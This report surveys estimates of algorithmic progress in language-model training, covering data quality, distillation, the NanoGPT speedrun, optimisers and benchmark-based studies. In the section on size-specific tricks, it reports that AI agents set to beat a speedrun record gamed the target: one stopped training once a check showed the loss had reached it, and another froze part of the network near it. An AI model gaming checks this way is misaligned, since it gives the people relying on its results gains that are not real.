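Patel and Han think their data gain could shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, but a large one may be able to learn from good pages without much harm from bad ones. Strict filtering also leaves less text. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered selection from Common Crawl, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, but a trillion-parameter model would need about 20 trillion under the usual reading of Chinchilla scaling. Its developer would have to repeat the text several times or accept lower-quality pages.

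Earlier evidence of this effect came from models that learn from images and captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that a popular filter, which kept about 10% of the examples, helped at low compute but hurt at high compute, where the model had seen each remaining example dozens of times.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same reversal in language models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, in some cases for many passes. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on four of the filtered versions than on the full sample, however long they trained it. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on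 the full sample once they were trained long enough. The test texts were fairly clean and included a corpus of educational pages, so the full sample's advantage did not come from resembling them.

Even text with its words in random order helped the larger models. When Mohri and colleagues added such documents to the sample, the model with 330 million parameters reached a lower loss than on the original sample alone, given enough training. Shuffled text still contains information about which words occur together. Large amounts of false text could do harm, but a brief search of Common Crawl for documents related to test questions found far more that supported the correct answer than contradicted it.

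The reversal depends on the amount of text available as well as on compute. Using samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues projected that training on the full 240-trillion-token archive would beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is some 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, so their projection implies that filtering is still worthwhile for today's largest models. Because the projection extends the sample size 24,000-fold, the crossing point could be far from 10³⁰ FLOP. Still, the advantage of filtering shrinks with compute, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. A 12-fold gain from better data at 10¹⁹ FLOP is therefore not a reliable estimate of the gain at 10²⁶.

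### Better data or better use of data

Developers have also changed how they use their data, which can look like an improvement in the data themselves. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used modern replications of GPT-2 to make this argument in 2026, before Patel and Han's experiment.

Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, trained a model that matched the largest GPT-2 model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. He used fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The original used an estimated 100 billion, three to four times as many. He matched the smallest GPT-2 model with fewer than 10 billion tokens, about a tenth of what OpenAI used if it also trained that model on 100 billion.

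Part of this saving comes from avoiding repetition. OpenAI's corpus had only about 11 billion tokens, so the original models probably trained on it about nine times, while the replications generally used each token once. Karpathy also chose the amount of text by the Chinchilla rule, which OpenAI did not know in 2019. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, with the amount of data held fixed, saved a factor of 2 to 4. He concludes that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently on a larger corpus of the same quality.

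A rough calculation supports a figure in or near that range. According to earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite, repeated text starts to lose value after about four passes. If the first four passes count fully and later passes add nothing, OpenAI's training was worth about 43 billion tokens of fresh text. Karpathy's replications would then imply that data quality gave at least a 4-fold gain for the smallest model and a 1.4-fold gain for the largest. These figures are uncertain because OpenAI never published the number of passes, and outside estimates range from 12 to 100.

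In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a later replication by Karpathy that cost about 600 times less to train. He guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, software optimisation by 2.5 and better data by 8. He had not checked this split in detail, and on Gundlach's account some of the factor of 8 would come from using data better rather than from better data.

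Patel and Han's 12-fold gain comes mostly from better text, at least on their benchmarks. Repeated text and poorly chosen model sizes explain little of it, because Patel and Han chose the best model size for every combination and even OpenWebText had enough text for their largest budget with little or no repetition. Their gain may exceed Gundlach's, which was 2- to 4-fold, because UltraFineWeb is newer than FineWeb-Edu, or because the tests are different. Gundlach warns that FineWeb-Edu might simply resemble HellaSwag. He finds the case for data stronger on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

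The choice of test also affects how to interpret the threefold gap between the total in Gundlach and colleagues' preprint and Ho and colleagues' estimate. Some readers attributed the gap to better data. Alex Fogelson, a coauthor of the preprint, replied that it does not claim this and that data need not account for the gap. Both totals measure progress by loss, but much of the benefit of better data may appear only on practical tasks. The gap is therefore not an estimate of data's contribution or an upper limit on it. Fogelson thought that many specific changes had improved many specific abilities, and that it is hard to count them all in the same units.

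### The compute left out of distillation

Some gains from data require compute that a developer has already used on another model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each token, the student receives the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that came next. Published figures for training compute usually cover only the student, so the student looks very efficient.

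*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a student with 66 million parameters trained from BERT, a Google model with 110 million. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on a set of language tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. Ho's review gives its training compute as 3% of BERT's, but that figure may come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later model that was not DistilBERT's teacher. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours and compared this with RoBERTa, which took 1,024 chips for a day. By that comparison, DistilBERT used 2.9% as many chip-hours.

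DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. Sanh and colleagues initialized it with half of BERT's trained layers, and starting from random values instead lowered its score by 3.7 points.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the full cost. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each prediction, it becomes

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

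N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher to produce its predictions, and training the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 7 billion parameters, trained on 140 billion tokens, teaches a student with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but the total is 6.3 × 10²¹, about 52 times as much.

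In experiments with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can beat ordinary training when a good teacher already exists, up to a compute level that rises with the size of the student. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a lower loss. A company that also sells access to the teacher, or uses it for many students, can reasonably count only part of the teacher's training compute toward each student.

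Distillation therefore does much more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to extend the frontier. As Ho points out, a developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to reach the capabilities of a much larger run that nobody has carried out. If a study includes distilled models but counts only their own compute, its estimate of algorithmic progress will wrongly include some of the growth in teachers' compute.

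### Synthetic text

The uncounted compute is often smaller when the larger model only writes or rewrites text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in a clearer style or as questions and answers. With large amounts of training text, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster. The comparison was with unfiltered web pages, so the gain over a well-filtered corpus could be smaller.

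Generating a token with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion operations, and training a 1-billion-parameter model on it takes about 6 billion. If a third of the training text is synthetic and the developer uses it only once, generating it raises the total compute by a factor of 1.8. The gain of 5 to 10 then falls to between 2.8 and 5.6. This still excludes the compute used to process the original pages and to train the model that generates the text. If the model trained on the text had 70 billion parameters, generation would add only about 1% to the compute. However, extrapolations by Kang and colleagues suggest that synthetic text helps larger models less.

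The model that writes the training text can also be small. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens in controlled experiments and found no benefit from using writers with more than 1 billion parameters. A writer of that size would add about 11% to the compute for the 1-billion-parameter student above. Uncounted compute is thus a serious problem for efficiency claims about distilled models, but it cannot explain most of the gain from rewritten text.

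## The NanoGPT speedrun: progress at a fixed small size

Patel and Han compared one model recipe per year. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a more detailed record of how recipes improve, because the data and the target loss stay the same and contributors document every advance. They compete to train a language model in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large corpus of web pages, and may use about 124 million parameters per token, like the smallest GPT-2. Contributors can change almost everything else, including the model's design, the optimiser, the training schedule and the software.

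### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The contest began in May 2024 with Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first nine improvements:

| Change | Minutes before and after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, newer encoding of word order | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 |
| New optimiser, Muon | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 |
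| Improvements to Muon | 24.9 to 22.3 | 1.12 |
| New activation function, extra normalisation, new starting values | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 |
| Muon's extra calculations shared among the chips | 15.2 to 13.1 | 1.16 |
| Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | 13.1 to 12.0 | 1.09 |
| Separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens | 12.0 to 10.8 | 1.11 |
| Extra connections that skip layers, and smaller changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 |
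| Lower-precision numbers | 8.2 to 7.8 | 1.05 |

The contest's best-known invention is an optimiser called Muon. AdamW, the standard optimiser, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon instead evens out the adjustment across each matrix of parameters, so that a few directions do not dominate.

By January 2025 the time had fallen to 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time reached 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR also used an AI model to help classify where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7 times, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a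 third of the later ones.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports the latest record, set in October, which cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The new method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. It sped up training by a larger factor than all the other records since the start of 2025 combined. The method may not transfer well to larger models, which could already have learned most of what the hints supply.

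### Operations saved and time saved

A record can come from doing fewer operations or from doing the same operations faster. In a May 2026 record, a small change to the attention step let the team cut 30 training steps, which saved 0.6 seconds (djdumpling, *modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). *Aster* (2026) reports an improvement of the second kind, in which an AI system of that name rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on the chips and cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

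Gundlach had AI models estimate the training tokens and FLOP behind each record up to early 2026. In these estimates, almost all of the time saved came from fewer operations, and faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Token counts are roughly consistent with this. Karpathy's original recipe used about 10 billion tokens, and *Turbo-Muon* (2025) puts the recipe that takes just under 3 minutes at 0.73 billion, so tokens fell about 14-fold while time fell about 15-fold.

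But the early records suggest that software helped more than this. Sharing Muon's calculations among the chips, upgrading PyTorch and using lower-precision numbers together sped up training by a factor of 1.33, without reducing the usual count of 6 operations per parameter per token. Both figures could be right if the 1.1 is a net result, with better software making up for other changes that made the chips less efficient. Steve Byrnes describes a similar effect at AI companies in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where engineers have to work hard just to keep using the same share of their chips' capacity as the chips get faster and training runs spread over more of them. This work doesn't show up as measured progress, even though the larger runs depend on it.

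Software may also have contributed more before the contest, because Karpathy's 2024 code was already highly optimised. Gundlach roughly estimated this earlier contribution from the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to $50,000 on training it in 2019, and Karpathy replicated it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach divided $50,000 by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations, mostly because the data was better and repeated less, which gives about $1,670. He attributes the remaining gap between that and $672, which he puts at 2.25-fold, to faster software and fuller use of the chips.

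Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes through the data could each be off by a factor of about four, so the software gain could be negligible or quite large. If OpenAI made 20 passes instead of the 10 he assumed, the estimate would fall below 1, meaning software had become slower. His hardware figure is also doubtful, because for the H100 he used a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, which Nvidia quotes for a mode that skips zeros and that ordinary training does not use. Using the normal peak, which is about half that, would roughly double the estimated software gain to between 4 and 5.

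Parker Whitfill's estimate of the software gain is much larger. According to METR, he found that training a GPT-2-level model on fixed hardware had become 707 times faster since 2019. He and Gundlach both estimate that FLOP efficiency grew by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. That leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for gains other than using fewer operations. METR contrasts the 707 with Gundlach's 75-fold cost reduction, but the 75 appears to be $50,000 divided by $672. If so, it includes cheaper chips and stops in 2024, so the two totals don't measure the same thing.

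### How the speedrun gives 1.6 times a year

Software accounts for a factor of 1.1 in the 31-fold speedup, which leaves a gain of about 28-fold from using fewer operations. Gundlach spreads this gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives 1.61 times a year, on the grounds that the contest started from a copy of a 2019 model and contributors then added years of published improvements in a few months. Spread over the 22 months in which contributors set the records, the same gain would be about 6 times a year.

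The records since January 2025 are better evidence of the pace of new ideas, because by then contributors had largely caught up with published research. In a July study, METR (2026) found that training time fell 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, about a twofold speedup per year. No single record in that period saved more than 8%. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and found no clear sign that improvements were getting harder to find. Two leading contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck.

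Gundlach compares his speedrun estimate of 1.61 times a year with the scaling experiments he and his colleagues ran. At about 10¹⁸ FLOP, those experiments imply a 155-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 1.58 times a year. He calls the match suspiciously close. The experiments cover a different period and include the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, while the speedrun starts with a Transformer.

The scaling experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun implies a 6.77-fold gain. The speedrun figure is its average rate compounded over four years, not a measurement of that period. If 2.85 is right, about a 10-fold gain must have come after 2023. METR attributes only a 1.6-fold gain to the contest's own inventions, so most of the 10-fold gain would have to come from other recent research or from tuning and adapting older ideas. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun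 gains do not scale to larger models or are over-optimised for the contest, and that the scaling experiments missed some real innovations.

To see which kinds of change mattered most, Gundlach also asked the AI model Claude to assign each record to a single category. Changes to the model's design mattered more than changes to the optimiser and the software. He spot-checked the results and found them fair, but many records combine several changes and count under only one category.

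### The medium track and the 1.5-billion-parameter runs

The contest also has a medium track, in which contributors train a model with about 350 million parameters to a loss of 2.92. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller gains there than on the small track. Most of them came at once, when contributors applied the small track's improvements to the larger model. This is good evidence that the recipe as a whole works at nearly three times the size, but it doesn't show which individual improvements still help at that size.

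Training curves for models with 1.5 billion parameters show a similar result, again with slightly larger gains at the small size. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Even these larger runs are tiny by current standards. Training 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and xAI used nearly 2 million times as much for Grok 4.

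Karpathy has since added many of the contest's improvements to nanochat, his project for training small chatbots. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he reports beating the largest GPT-2 model's average score on 22 tests for about $73 in January 2026, a ninth of what his 2024 replication cost. Nanochat's documentation on Mintlify lists such a run at 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a sixth of the 2.7 × 10²⁰ above. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from using fewer operations, but the comparison is loose because Karpathy used a different test in 2024.

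Muon has spread furthest beyond the speedrun. Two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were trained with it. This suggests that Muon is useful at that scale, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saves.

### Optimisers compared at several sizes

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows through controlled experiments that many comparisons between new optimisers and AdamW used a poorly tuned AdamW. Developers had often claimed from such comparisons that their optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster. In one widely copied recipe, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

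The team tuned 11 optimisers separately, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and with one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. For each model size, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against training tokens and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each of the other optimisers. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens as the best optimisers, including Muon, at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times as many at 300 to 520 million, and only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, Muon's average score on practical tests was no better than AdamW's (66.98 against 67.15). Muon's extra calculations can also add up to 10% to the time per step, which would cancel most of a 1.1-fold saving in tokens.

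A scaling law the team fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This prediction is weak because it extends beyond the largest model tested and because the 1.2-billion-parameter models may have been poorly tuned. Their settings came from a formula fitted to smaller models, and the team checked that formula with a full search only for AdamW. Small tuning errors can reverse the ranking, so poor settings may explain part of Muon's decline. At a given model size, the speedup grew with the amount of training text. Developers who train on far more text than the Chinchilla amount might therefore keep more of the gain, though another optimiser, Soap, beat Muon at 16 times that amount.

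*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports that Muon gets worse as models grow, but that a variant called D-Muon did well in every setting, so the decline may be specific to one version of Muon. In the largest runs, with 720 million parameters, the optimisers AdEMAMix and MARS did best. Wen and colleagues, who found Muon better than MARS, attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Their own experiments used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the small experiments in the 2025 paper used 20,000 to 100,000.

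Recent gains over a well-tuned Muon are small. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports a test of a new optimiser on a speedrun track that counts training updates instead of seconds. The optimiser needed 3,200 updates to reach about the same loss as Muon did in 3,250, a saving of 1.5%. The model had 162 million parameters, and the settings were developed for that track.

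### Shrinking gains and tricks for one size

Unlike the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale, some gains shrink because the new method starts ahead but its loss falls more slowly as compute grows. In Wen and colleagues' results, the speedup over AdamW falls from 1.4 to 1.1 as the number of parameters rises ninefold. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would reach 1 at about 3 billion parameters, and AdamW would be the better choice for larger models. Such a gain is still real for small models, and researchers can estimate where it ends by measuring it at a few sizes.

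Other speedrun gains follow no such trend, because they depend on details of one model and one target. Gundlach's colleague Zachary Brown calls them scale-specific. Examples include learning-rate adjustments that help only at a particular size. METR saw extreme cases when it had AI agents try to improve a record from March 2026. One agent stopped training as soon as a check showed that the loss had reached the target. Another froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer would have rejected both changes as too brittle. He or she would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but considered their adjustments "less useful for helping out on other models".

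Such tricks are common in the speedrun because contributors keep whatever works at 124 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments have the opposite bias, because the researchers tested changes that had already proved important in larger models. The speedrun's rate of improvement, 1.6 times a year, therefore includes some gains that larger models would lose and misses any that appear only in larger training runs.

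## Commercial models since 2023: benchmark scores and training compute

Speedrun contributors can compare losses because they all test their models on the same text. Developers of commercial models no longer publish comparable losses. They use different tokenizers and test texts, and they train their models further after pre-training, which can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of web text. Researchers therefore measure these models' performance with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and combine the scores with estimates of training compute.

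A new benchmark is usually too hard for most existing models, and within a year or two it is too easy for the best ones, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, and the estimates of algorithmic progress they have published since late 2025 range from a factor of about 2.5 per year to a factor of about 60.

### The least compute yet used to reach each score

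The most direct method is to pick a score and track over time the least training compute any developer has used to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The compute estimates came mainly from Epoch AI's database, and the scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

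For each score level, Scher listed the models that had reached it in order of release and kept only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. Scher then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time, and its slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
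| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 times |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 times |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 times |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
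| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 times |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11 times |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6 times |

The median of these rates is 16 times a year, so the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the logarithms of the rates with subjective weights, giving no weight to the three highest levels because each had only two models. The resulting rate is 57 times a year, which Scher rounds to 60, or a halving every two months.

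The line for a score of 45 accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 16 and 57 (on a log scale). Without that line, the weighted average would be 25 times a year. The line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute or less, although algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3, the rate at this level is still about 3,000 times a year, so at least one other model on the line is also unusual.

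Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the overall result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Scher repeated the analysis without those two models and got 44 times a year for the weighted average and 16 for the median. Shah accepted that his objection was wrong, but still considered the method unreliable because its results vary so much. When Scher used only the most trustworthy compute estimates, the rates for individual levels ranged from 1.2 to about 19,000 times a year.

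Two Alibaba models give a rate near the top of Scher's range. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11 times less. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 46 a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and writes much longer answers.

Errors in the compute estimates tend to make progress look faster. The method uses the lowest compute at each level, so a model whose compute is badly underestimated will end up on the line, while most overestimates have no effect. An early version of the analysis estimated progress at about 200 times a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

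Scher's overall estimate of the pace, which also draws on other studies, is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Scher and Shah disagreed more about the method than the pace. When asked how far the minimum compute needed to match a leading September 2025 DeepSeek model would fall over the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction and Shah about a 13-fold one.

### A common scale for models and benchmarks

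Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the vision study. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

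To separate methods from compute, the team assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer needs e^(Δb/k) times less compute for the same capability.

k is difficult to estimate because newer models generally have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all of them would attribute some of the effect of the methods to compute. The team therefore estimated k within families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. It had enough data for three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, whose average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),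 or about 6, each year.

These figures imply that better methods and data supplied about 0.30 of the yearly gain of 0.55, or 54%, and that compute supplied the remaining 0.25 or so. With k = 0.168, a gain of 0.25 requires 4.4 times as much compute, which is consistent with the growth of 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI measured directly.

The estimate is very sensitive to k because k is in an exponent. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives a factor of 4 a year, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a factor of 20. Including their errors, the estimates for the three families range from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it.

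Other choices gave different answers from much the same data:

| Method | Times per year |
|---|---|
| k from all models, most capable models only | 2.7 |
| k from model families, including distilled models | 5 |
| k from model families (main estimate) | 6 |
| k from model families, models with the highest b at each date | 9 |
| Least compute for each capability, as in Scher's method | 10 (median; 2 to 400) |
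| One regression on compute and release date | 20 |

The formula also assumes that newer methods give the same gain at every level of compute. If they raised k instead of b, the gain would grow with compute, but the team didn't have enough data to test this.

### Task length as a measure of capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon instead of benchmark scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks mostly involve software. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

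The method is otherwise close to the one in *A Rosetta Stone*. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute gave a horizon 2.8 times as long. At that rate, doubling the horizon every seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly 4-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for better methods, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37.

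This estimate includes post-training and concerns economically valuable work. But the exponent comes from only two model families, and for Qwen the team had to infer time horizons from other benchmarks. The result also depends on the period. Tadepalli uses METR's revised series, in which the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. With the same exponent and training compute growing 4 to 5 times a year, the formula would give an estimate of 14 to 18 times a year. Progress may have sped up, or the exponent from ordinary models may not apply to reasoning models.

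### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes the scores of 809 models on one benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro. It explains each score by the model's compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is a factor of roughly 3.5 per year.

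Differences between models were much larger than this. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times. Even within one company, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th. A method that tracks the least compute used to reach each score follows only the most efficient models, so it can show a steep fall in compute while the typical model improves slowly. The least compute needed for a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the study period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

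Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute. This is a share of the score, not of the improvement in scores. But they also calculate that the growth in compute was enough to explain the whole improvement.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the best models do at a given level of pre-training compute. They fitted curves to the top scores of earlier models and checked them against later ones. The curves still described later models well on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable score in mathematics kept rising. Rapid gains in efficiency should have raised all the curves, so this is evidence that progress since 2022 has been uneven across tasks. However, scores would also change little on a benchmark where many models were already near the maximum, even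 if methods improved quickly.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Unlike most of the other figures, Scher's measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, at the compute their developers use. Catch-up progress helps a company that wants to copy last year's best model, but forecasts of new capabilities depend on frontier progress.

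Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers know that the capability is possible and often learn how to get it. They can also use the model's output to train smaller ones. Scher counts the resulting savings as real progress, because future developers will have existing models to learn from too. *A Rosetta Stone* leaves out models known to be distilled, because its estimate is meant to describe the frontier. Leaving them out explains little of the difference between the two results, since including them changed the estimate only from 6 to 5. When Ho and colleagues used a method like Scher's, their median rose to 10, so the method appears to matter more.

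Frontier progress is harder to observe because measuring it directly would require training a model with today's compute and the methods of several years ago, which no company has a reason to do. Researchers have to extrapolate from small families of old models, and the selection bias that Whitfill found in the eight-month estimate can also affect these studies.

### Guessed compute and tuning to benchmarks

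Most companies do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from chips, training time or a model's speed, and these estimates can be badly wrong. Mertens and colleagues say that the compute of the top-scoring model in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run. Mertens and colleagues also start from a weak model, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Llama 2. Compute would still have grown far more than 7.5-fold under any plausible correction, but its exact share of the progress is doubtful.

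The choice of test can exaggerate progress as well. Developers train models for the kinds of tasks in popular benchmarks, and test questions sometimes leak into training data. Scher's index gives considerable weight to multi-step tasks that involve software tools. Very few developers trained models for such tasks in 2023, so older models do worse on the index than they would have on the tests of their time.

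Ho and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they do not. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 higher on the published set, a difference that could be due to chance. With k = 0.168, a difference of 0.12 is equivalent to a doubling of compute. That would be a modest error in a comparison spanning several years but a serious one in a comparison spanning a few months. The test could also miss tuning that raises scores on both kinds of benchmark.

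### Post-training and reasoning models

Much of the recent improvement has come after pre-training. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 how much more training compute would be needed to match individual improvements of this kind, such as letting a model use tools. According to Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI, most were equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. These gains were on particular tasks, and improvements to the same model can overlap, so the estimates cannot simply be multiplied together to get a rate of progress.

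Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, brought a larger change. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models had a gain of roughly 10 times on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the institute's research, compares this with the gain from the Transformer, which Ho's 2024 study put at 9.6 times. However, the gain from reasoning models was a single step, and it may not carry over to work outside science and mathematics.

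None of these studies properly counts the compute that developers use for post-training. Suppose an old model needed 10²⁵ FLOP and a new one matches it with 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. If the developer used another 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the gain is 5 times, but counting only pre-training would put it at 10. Scher assumes that post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in the data, with Grok 4 as an exception. That assumption becomes less safe as companies do more post-training. OpenAI, for example, used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

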